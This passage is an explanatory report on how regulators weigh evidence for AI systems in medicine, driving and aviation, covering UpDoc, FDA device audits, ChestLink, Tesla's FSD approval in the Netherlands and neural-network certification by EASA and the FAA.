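But d-Nav's patients typed in their readings or sent them from a meter, whereas UpDoc's can speak theirs. Suppose a patient says that their blood sugar was 180 yesterday and 110 this morning. If the language model records 180 as today's reading, the algorithm will work as designed but use the wrong number, and the patient may take too much insulin. Innolitics also considers the main risk to be that the model extracts the wrong facts. Symptoms are probably harder to extract than numbers. A patient who feels "a bit wobbly" may have dangerously low blood sugar, and the safety lock only helps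 if the software recognises that as a symptom.

The public documents contain no figures on how often the software gets a spoken reading wrong or misses a symptom, or on whether it makes more errors with some accents. UpDoc's plan for future changes requires data imported from other devices to match manually entered values exactly, so the FDA clearly considered correct inputs important. The agency may also have seen test results for speech, but nobody outside it and the company can check.

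Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a related system in a randomized trial of 32 adults, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. Participants who used the voice assistant reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those given standard care, and took their insulin more reliably. Innolitics traces UpDoc back to this research. However, the trial ended in 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly launched a product using language models, and the FDA's public files on UpDoc do not cite the trial.

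The trial was also far too small to detect rare errors reliably. If the assistant caused a dangerous mistake for one patient in 100, even a trial in which all 32 people used it would have a 72% chance of including no such mistakes.

Steptoe expects later companies to let the language model make slightly more of the decision with each product. The evidence for UpDoc would be a poor precedent for those products, because it depends on the model playing no part in setting the dose.

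### What audits of the public evidence found

Researchers have counted how often the public record contains the kind of evidence IDx-DR had. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the FDA's documents on 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218, and did not specify for 180. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 earlier clearances, many of which are also in the larger sample.

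In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) instead looked for trials that companies had entered in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and that the FDA's summary pages linked to.

| Audit | Devices | Prospective evidence | Results for subgroups of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, listed by August 2024 | 53 (5.9%), including 12 randomized trials | By sex, 145 (16%); by age, 117 (13%) |
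| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared by July 2023 | 53 (7.7%) | 60 (8.7%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, authorized by December 2025 | 34 (2.5%) with a registered trial, a few of them retrospective | 9 (0.7%) |

Information on the number of test sites is also scarce. Lin and colleagues found it for only 127 devices, or 18%, and the median among those devices was four sites. The typical sample was about 300 patients or scans. Reporting has improved somewhat, with subgroup results available for 19% of the devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones.

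These audits measure what the FDA published, which is less than what it saw, as both 2025 audits acknowledge. The company usually writes the 510(k) summary and may leave out anything it is not required to include. Aidoc's summary, for example, lists the age, sex and scanner make for its test scans but gives no results for each group, although the rules for this type of device require test sets large enough to estimate them. Its conclusion also describes the product as a tool for finding pulmonary embolism, which is not among the 11 findings. That description looks like text left over from an earlier submission.

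The samples also include products that hardly need a clinical study, such as Windecker and colleagues' example of software that generates work lists for radiologists. The count by Abulibdeh and colleagues is probably the least complete, since it misses unregistered studies and any trial that the FDA's page did not link to. They found three devices with a registered trial on patient outcomes, but the others may have been tested in studies they did not count, so their title is too strong.

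Still, even if the FDA's reviewers saw unpublished evidence, a hospital choosing between two products can't use it. Half of the 505 clinical studies that Windecker and colleagues found had no stated design, and only 183 included a figure for sensitivity. If the FDA already has the missing results, publishing them would cost far less than running new trials.

### ChestLink: a European decision

In the European Union, an organisation called a notified body, often a private company, checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lets the maker apply the CE mark and sell across the Union. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, got its mark in March 2022. The software looks for chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal, reports on those without a radiologist, and leaves the rest to humans. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging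 application* calls it the first autonomous product of its kind to win approval. The certificate itself describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device", according to the quotation in Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*.

ChestLink needs to be much more sensitive than IDx-DR. Many people tested with IDx-DR would otherwise have had no eye examination, so finding 87% of cases is a large gain. ChestLink replaces a radiologist who would have read the X-ray, and a patient whose X-ray it wrongly reports as healthy may not have it checked by anyone else.

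According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, Oxipit said that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. If 300 of a hospital's next 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, software with that sensitivity would wrongly report about three patients as healthy. The sample is far larger than the 900 patients in the IDx-DR trial, but its size doesn't show how anyone determined which X-rays were abnormal. If a single radiologist's routine report counted as the truth, any abnormality that both the radiologist and the software missed would be scored as a correct result.

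A study with a stronger reference standard came after the mark. Danish researchers collected X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two specialist chest radiologists read the X-rays without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*).

Outsiders can learn less about the European decision than about any of the three American ones. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and ChestLink is one class below that. In 2025, Windecker and colleagues noted that Europe had no public list of AI devices like the FDA's.

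Oxipit introduces ChestLink in a way that addresses a weakness in the American files, where a test at six or ten sites may not predict performance at the next one. It first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays. It then runs it in the background while radiologists report as usual, and Oxipit and the hospital's staff together review every disagreement between the software and the radiologists. ChestLink starts sending out its own reports only after these steps.

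## Judging the evidence for driving systems

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The RDW spent more than 18 months on the decision and, unlike the FDA, ran its own tests. It probably learned a good deal about how the software drives. There is much less public evidence about how often a car will crash when an ordinary owner is supervising. Other European countries have been arguing about the approval ever since.

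### A system that did not fit the rules

Driver assistance systems in Europe can get approval under UN Regulation 171, an international standard. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it covers systems that help control a car's motion for sustained periods without taking over the whole driving task. BMW's new motorway assistant fits the standard. According to BMW Group's *SMART, SAFE, SYMBIOTIC* (2025), BMW was the first carmaker in Germany to get approval under it.

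Tesla's system does much more than the standard allows. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence that the company prepared for regulators, requests five exemptions. Tesla wanted the car to be able to:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, if it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on all other roads
- start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver for not paying attention
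- exceed the standard's limit on sideways acceleration
- drive faster than the speed limit it has detected, in some cases, to match the traffic.

The standard also fits the software poorly because it treats functions such as lane keeping separately, whereas a single neural network determines the Tesla's whole path. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, some exemptions in the Dutch approval exist only for this reason.

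The RDW therefore used the EU's Article 39 procedure, which requires the maker to show that its product is at least as safe as one that meets the current requirements. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other member states choose to recognise it. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If the member states refuse it, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

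Ford used the same procedure for its hands-free motorway system. A positive vote would affect other carmakers, because the Commission would have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any carmaker could use the adapted rules. As with a De Novo authorization in the United States, a weak first decision could therefore lower the standard for later products.

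### What the RDW examined

The RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system on. It compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD but met European safety rules, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

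Tesla also reports more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents covering over 400 requirements, according to heise's *Tesla names new date for FSD approval in Europe*. Its dashboard adds more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each a single encounter with something like a traffic light or a crosswalk. The car passed 99.2% of the tests at intersections and 98.9% of the 6,974 at roundabouts, where it failed about 77. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

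Those pass rates are less impressive over a whole journey. If a car crosses 50 intersections and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.992^50, or about a third. That may be fine for a system with an attentive supervisor, but it makes safety depend heavily on that person.

### How much the kilometres can show

Serious crashes are rare, so a car can cover a great distance without one and still be dangerous. If crashes of a given kind happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

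The RDW has not said that the 1.8 million km passed without a crash. Even if there were none, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 600,000 km. After the approval, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". That puts the rate of such incidents at no more than about one per 8 million km.

For comparison, NHTSA's figure for American roads in 2023 was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death per 128 million km.

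| Distance without the event | Highest rate that remains plausible | Compared with the US death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 million km | 1 per 600,000 km | About 210 times as high |
| 24 million km | 1 per 8 million km | 16 times as high |
| 384 million km | 1 per 128 million km | The same |

At the early Dutch pace, the cars would need roughly three years without a death to reach the last row. Even that comparison would be lenient, because the American figure includes old cars and drunk drivers, and Dutch roads are safer. No regulator could collect this much evidence before approving a system, so the lack of it is not a good reason to refuse approval. But without it, claims that European driving has shown that the system saves lives deserve scepticism.

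The 24 million km rule out a very high rate of serious trouble. The RDW has not defined "relevant", so it is unclear how much else they rule out. US police reports covered about 6.1 million crashes in 2023, or one per 850,000 km. At that rate, 24 million km would include about 28 crashes. Either the Teslas did far better than that or the RDW is leaving out some crashes, perhaps minor ones and those that the software did not cause. Tesla's dashboard makes a similar exclusion. It reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of European testing, and Tesla itself decided which collisions fit that description.

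The rule of three also applies to test runs. If the car had passed all 1,000 of the RDW's runs, the failure rate on similar runs would probably be below 3 in 1,000. A test run can provide far more evidence than a few kilometres of ordinary driving, because the tester can choose a situation that a motorist meets once a year. But the RDW has not published the pass rate or what counted as a pass.

The total distance also doesn't show how little of the driving was on some types of road. Tesla's European test cars covered about 423,000 miles on motorways in 2025 but fewer than 42,000 on small local streets, where the speed limit is typically under 30 km/h. Even with no crashes on those streets, the upper bound on the crash rate would be one per 22,000 km, a distance many people drive in two years.

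### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

The RDW's choice of comparison was sensible. New cars in Europe already have automatic emergency braking, so a buyer's real alternative to FSD is a recent car that has this braking but not FSD. Tesla's dashboard also compares FSD with early Teslas that had no active safety features, a much easier standard to beat. Compared with those cars, Tesla reports 71% to 90% fewer major collisions in North America.

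Even with the right baseline, the European data compare different kinds of drivers. Tesla's professional engineering drivers supervised the cars with FSD, while ordinary owners drove the others. For *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), Reuters asked seven traffic safety researchers to examine Tesla's studies. They objected to this comparison because trained drivers know the system better, and they found the sample too small to compare crash rates. Tesla's dashboard lists about 756,000 European miles with FSD in 2025, compared with 8.9 billion driven manually by owners of Teslas with active safety features.

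Tesla therefore relied on substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and use of the indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor measures of danger. They thought hard braking was better, but said its relation to crash rates is not well established. Tesla reports 77% to 97% fewer automatic emergency braking events in Europe with FSD on, but the car records such an event only if it detects an obstacle. If it fails to detect a cyclist, nothing appears in this measure unless there is a crash.

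The RDW's review of the statistics does not answer these objections. Even if its experts confirmed that every number was accurate and complete, the comparison would still mix the effect of the software with the effect of a professional driver.

North America has enough data to compare actual collisions. Customers there drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, and Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on road type, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people switch FSD off in snow or at confusing junctions, manual driving will look less safe than it is.

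The American figures may also not apply to the European software. When the RDW announced its approval, it stressed that the European and American versions are not comparable. This is a reasonable answer to critics who cite US investigations of FSD, but it also undermines Tesla's American crash statistics as evidence about the European version, and they are the only statistics based on enough driving to measure serious crashes. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) quotes the RDW as saying that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics and did its own extensive testing.

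The researchers all said that Tesla's study provides no evidence for the company's main public claim, that FSD prevents fatal crashes. The RDW did not need to accept that claim, because Article 39 requires only equivalent safety. But Tesla's comparison is too weak to show an improvement, and for the same reason it cannot rule out a moderate increase in crashes.

### The driver as the main safeguard

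According to Traficom, the system manages risk primarily by relying on the driver to monitor and intervene. The driver is harder to test than the software.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that a capable system makes drivers less attentive. The RDW replies that sensors continuously check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns inattentive drivers and eventually locks them out of the system for a while. In April the RDW said that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in its later explanation it said only that the system was "at least as safe".

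This kind of monitoring can detect a driver who is reading a newspaper, but it is less clear that it can detect one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. Traficom also raised the concern that a driver whose hands are free must first reach for the wheel, which may be turning. Finnish officials were particularly concerned about sudden mistakes at high speed or on ice.

Tesla's best evidence on driver attention comes from 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had warned the driver in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them, but that is still about 13 million lane changes. One of the exemptions Tesla requested would let the European system change lanes that soon after a warning too. The 2.5% figure also comes from the American monitoring system and counts only the lapses that system detected.

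The makers of IDx-DR, the eye test, dealt with a similar problem by having novices take the photographs in their trial. A carmaker could recruit ordinary owners, let them use the system for a few months, then measure on a closed track how they respond to a staged mistake. The RDW has not said whether it required anything like this. The 24 million km in the Netherlands are better evidence than the engineers' driving in this respect, because members of the public were supervising. But that is only about 600 km per car, and drivers may need longer than that to become complacent.

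### Speeding with permission

The approved system initially let drivers set a maximum speed up to 50% above the limit the car had detected. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed speeding, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Traficom reports two justifications for the feature: the car sometimes misreads a limit and would otherwise go too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom accepted that the feature adds flexibility but noted that it also allows deliberate speeding.

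凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, describes a July test in which the Belgian road safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with the system for about 400 km over three days. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h, and often displayed a limit of 50 even after recognising a sign for 30. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal. However, the group found the car cautious around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them.

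Three days of driving by a campaign group can't establish how common these errors are across Europe, but they do show errors that a regulator could easily check. The Flemish transport department, which had approved the system, replied that the driver remains fully responsible and must be ready to intervene. That means the driver gets the fine, but a driver who trusts the number on the screen may not realise that anything needs correcting.

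Tesla's own study of speeding used 708 European samples in which the car had exceeded the limit it detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This finding is relevant to the risk of a collision between cars on a fast road, but it is much less reassuring on a residential street, where the main danger is to a child who steps out, and a car doing 44 in a 30 zone takes much longer to stop than one doing 30.

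Jakobi reports that Tesla has since cut the maximum excess over the speed limit to 10% and made it reset to zero each time the car starts. This deals with most deliberate speeding but not with misread signs, since a car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone could still drive at 55.

### What the public and other governments can check

The RDW has declined to publish the reasoning behind its safety finding, saying the file contains Tesla's trade secrets. Kirkham and Mannes report that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, and that experts in European vehicle safety law think the RDW is withholding far too much. ETSC asked the RDW to publish its evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of the crash avoidance systems EU law already requires, along with a description of the driver monitoring. Oddly, anyone can read Tesla's case for its product but not the regulator's assessment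 of it. The FDA's summaries have many gaps, but the one for IDx-DR at least lets an outsider recalculate the sensitivity.

Other regulators can see more than the public can. Traficom, for example, has been going through the approval documents with Tesla and the RDW. But Claims Journal found that many countries are relying heavily on the Dutch work, so it matters how independent that work was.

Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla repeatedly asked the RDW to reduce the intensity of its review. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla wanted the RDW to accept its own test reports instead of sending an inspector to witness tests, and that the RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. The RDW told Reuters that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence. That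 may well be true, and watching a test by video is not necessarily much worse than being there, but publishing the test results would be a more convincing answer.

### Before the December vote

By early December, 12 EU states had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi. Recognising an approval at home is a separate decision from voting for it in Brussels, and the states in favour must also represent 65% of the EU's population, so the 12 recognitions do not mean that Tesla is three votes short. Germany, with nearly a fifth of that population, has not recognised the approval, but its transport minister wants a fast EU-wide one (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

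The committee of EU member states has discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting. According to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026), the draft agenda for that date is the first to list a possible vote. Tesla has already renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h and made the attention warnings come earlier. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 4 December) reports that the Commission still wants more changes for safety reasons and that Elon Musk hopes for approval in December.

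The objections have therefore made the product somewhat safer, whatever the outcome. They have not produced better evidence about supervision by ordinary drivers.

### Drive Pilot and the safety case

In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, under UN Regulation 157. Mercedes released the system in Germany in May 2022, according to Teslarati. Because the driver was allowed to look away, Mercedes could not rely on the driver to catch the software's mistakes as they happened.

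Regulation 157 normally requires the system to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and to stop the car if the driver does not respond. It also describes situations, such as another car cutting in, where the system must avoid a crash if a skilled and attentive human could. Slow motorway traffic involves relatively few kinds of event, so testers can cover a large share of them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also has to handle roundabouts, cyclists and icy country roads, and Tesla can ask regulators to assume that the driver will help.

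Mercedes also had to document its safety concept for an audit. UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for automated driving that make such an audit central. Under these rules, the maker prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in the conditions where it will operate. The authority audits the argument and how the maker manages safety, then checks some of the claims with its own tests on tracks and roads.

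A maker might claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The safety case for that claim would list what could go wrong, such as dark clothing, a dirty camera or a child too short to be seen over a bonnet. For each, it would give results from simulations and track tests, and describe what the car does if it detects the pedestrian late. An auditor can pick the weakest evidence and ask to see the test repeated.

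This approach can address dangers too rare to show up in 1.8 million km of driving. Its main weakness is that the maker writes the list, and an auditor may not notice what is missing. Traficom made the related point about Tesla that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it was not trained for. Driving on public roads remains useful for finding those situations, even when the distance is far too short to measure a death rate.

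## Judging the evidence for aircraft and air traffic systems

Aviation regulators mostly judge flight software by how engineers built it, because test flights alone can't establish that it is safe. On a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

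The existing way of judging evidence works well for software that people write line by line, but not for a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations whose numbers, called weights, come from training. EASA, the European agency, has been developing a replacement since about 2020, while the FAA has handled neural networks project by project. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have certified a neural network for an aircraft function whose failure could cause a crash.

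### From a requirement to a line of code

The maker first assesses what would happen if each function failed. Worse consequences require a higher assurance level, on a scale from E (lowest) to A (highest), as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains. The DO-178C standard lists what the developer must do at each level. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes it as the primary document that the FAA and EASA use to approve aircraft software. Air traffic software on the ground has a similar standard with its own levels, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the US aerospace trade association AIA.

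For a function that warns the pilot if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, engineers write a high-level requirement, then break it into low-level ones, such as how often to read the altimeter and what to do if two sensors give different readings. Programmers write code for each low-level requirement. Reviewers trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and trace the code back to the requirements. If they find code that doesn't trace to any requirement, someone has to justify it or remove it.

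Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Code that the tests never reach indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody requested.

Level D is much easier to meet. The developer has to show that the software satisfies its high-level requirements, but the objectives on low-level requirements and code coverage don't apply.

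### Where a neural network breaks the chain

If a function has to spot other aircraft in a camera image, engineers can still write a high-level requirement, such as detecting 95% of aircraft within two kilometres in daylight. They can't break it down further, because nobody knows what any particular weight should be. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that people can't interpret the weights, so reviewers can't trace them to requirements.

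Measuring test coverage doesn't help, because the network uses every neuron, or simple computing unit, on every image, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The code that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. Engineers can test that loop thoroughly without learning whether the network will detect a glider against a cloud.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) checked a network that reads airport signs against the DO-178C objectives for level C. It found it practically infeasible to identify the requirements that training had in effect created, and found no relevant measure of coverage. The proposed design uses two different networks so that one can catch the other's mistakes. This is a standard technique in aviation, but two networks trained on similar pictures may both misread the same faded sign.

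The network installed in an aircraft may also differ slightly from the one that engineers trained. They usually train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a small processor in the aircraft, and the conversion can change some outputs.

### Learning assurance, step by step

With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but machine learning breaks that link. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is guidance without legal force, proposes to require evidence about data, training and testing instead. This evidence, called learning assurance, is meant to give regulators as much confidence as they have with conventional software that errors have been found and fixed.

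The developer of the aircraft detector would first define its operating conditions, including distances, weather, light and the types of aircraft to detect. All the later evidence applies only within those conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving limited guidance on turning such operating assumptions into evidence about a network. An engineer told only to cover "daylight", for example, wouldn't know how many images to collect with the sun low and directly behind the other aircraft.

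The developer then has to show that the data cover those conditions and that the labels are correct. If five conditions matter and each has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer images, but a test set built that way may miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as haze, a white aircraft and snow on the ground. It will also miss problems caused by conditions the engineers didn't list.

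During training, the developer records the data, settings and tools behind each version so that an auditor can trace how the final model was produced. Developers who want credit for the training process must also qualify the tools. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers to rely on evidence about the finished model, which must be locked.

The developer also has to put a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than in its tests. In a simple version of this calculation, the developer tests n independent examples that represent real use. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then no higher than:

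observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. Getting it down to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million examples.

Independent test examples are hard to get. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 images, but they may all show the same aircraft, and a network that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. It makes more sense to count encounters. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Iris Automation, which made detection systems for drones, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its software. If a company kept that many encounters for testing and its detector missed no aircraft, the true miss rate could still be about one in 5,700. That rate would be excellent for a device that helps a pilot look for other aircraft, but it is far too high for a function that must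 almost never fail.

After converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer must show that the conversion did not degrade the model. If the processor later changes, the developer must analyze which evidence to produce again.

Finally, the system needs monitoring in flight. A monitor can detect that an image is too dark or that a suggested altitude exceeds the aircraft's limits. Detecting that the system has missed another aircraft is much harder, because the monitor would have to find that aircraft itself. It would need another source of information, such as radar, and many gliders and small drones don't broadcast their position.

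EASA initially planned to accept only systems whose learned parts were at level C or below and were trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. It also said that a network would not get a lower level just because it was a small part of a larger system.

### EASA's first proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

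The general standards will not be enough to approve a product. EASA planned a further proposal for 2026 that would fit the standards into the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

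A draft concept paper from June 2026 extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Applicants, meanwhile, are still trying to get simple assistance approved. Writing the guidance this early could save time later, but EASA has very little practical experience to draw on.

### Daedalean's landing and traffic systems

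EASA developed much of its method in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss startup. The first studied a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image to guide a landing. The main result, published in 2020, was a "W-shaped" development process. Conventional development goes down one side of a V, from requirements to code, and back up the other, from small tests to tests of the whole system. The W adds another V for preparing data, training the model and checking it. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* calls this an essential finding.

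The second project, on detecting other air traffic, ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. A developer could have covered every distance and type of weather on the list and still missed this error. Once engineers knew which shape the network was responding to, they could add pictures of cones and of other helicopters. This is a good reason to study how a network reaches its answers as well as how often it is right.

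These projects explored how certification could work but did not certify anything. Daedalean's attempt to get its PilotEye system approved has been slower. PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of small aircraft about traffic, including gliders and drones that carry no transponder. Daedalean's partner Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the product at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*.

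According to Daedalean, both agencies had issued papers by April 2022 setting out the special questions that the network raised. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, described certification as still under way. The network may not be the cause of the delay, since the cameras, computer and installation also need approval.

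PilotEye is only an aid, so the pilot should still be looking outside if it fails. But pilots may look outside less once they have it, a concern that also applies to Tesla's drivers. EASA (2026) warns authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role must be workable.

### The FAA starts with one small function

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual products before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for starting with lower-risk uses and keeping existing aviation methods unless they prove inadequate. It also calls for treating AI as a tool rather than a human, because calling AI a "copilot" can obscure the designer's responsibility.

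Collins Aerospace took up the offer with a network that suggests the best cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins sent the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training. Evans reports that the two worked together for more than a year. They agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper, a document for settling novel questions in a particular project.

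This shows that a company can satisfy the FAA about how to certify a neural network, at least on paper and at a low assurance level. But Collins picked an easy case. The objectives that neural networks can't meet don't apply at level D. The network also replaced a slower conventional calculation, which engineers can use to work out the correct altitude for as many test cases as they like. They couldn't test a network that interprets camera images this way, because no formula gives the correct answer for an image.

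The agencies also differ on what evidence matters most. The FAA worries that the industry's draft standard pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for, and then measure, properties such as:

- the expected error and the confidence in that figure
- how much the output changes after a small change in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs
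- what the model does with inputs outside its operating conditions.

I think the FAA is right to put measurements first, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad network. But measurements depend on the test data, and an examiner has to look at the process to find out whether those data were good.

### A joint standard, still in draft

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, so a company can give both regulators largely the same evidence. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a similar shared standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

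The committee formed in 2019. An early ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only supervised models that don't change in use, and only up to level C. It will not cover cybersecurity or human factors. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

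### What regulators have approved

| Type of system | Examples | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-critical aircraft functions | Landing guidance from a camera | No known certified neural network |
| Advice to pilots | Collins's cruising altitude; PilotEye | FAA agreed a method for Collins; PilotEye still under review in October 2025 |
| Drone flights | Iris Automation's detection of other aircraft | Regulators can permit the flight without certifying the network |
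| Air traffic tools on the ground | Predicting climb rates; spacing arrivals | EASA uses these as demonstrations of its guidance |
| Maintenance | Finding damage in X-rays; predicting corrosion | Approval of the tool may be unnecessary if people check all its results |
| Collision avoidance tables | ACAS X | In the latest standards, but not a neural network |

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. But EASA's September 2026 account of its work, written for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists guidance, research and proposed rules without naming an approved product. Neither agency has a public list of learned components like the FDA's list of AI devices, so a low-level approval could have gone unnoticed.

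A drone operator can ask the FAA for permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and may rely on a machine-learned detector to avoid other aircraft. The FAA can take into account that the drone is small, flies low and stays over empty land. Its permission is therefore weak evidence that the same detector would be acceptable on a passenger aircraft.

For maintenance software and other tools, EASA asks whether anyone checks the output. If an inspector fully and independently verifies every result, the tool may not need approval of its own. If the inspector examines only the parts the software flags, nobody will see the cracks it misses, so the software needs evidence to match that risk.

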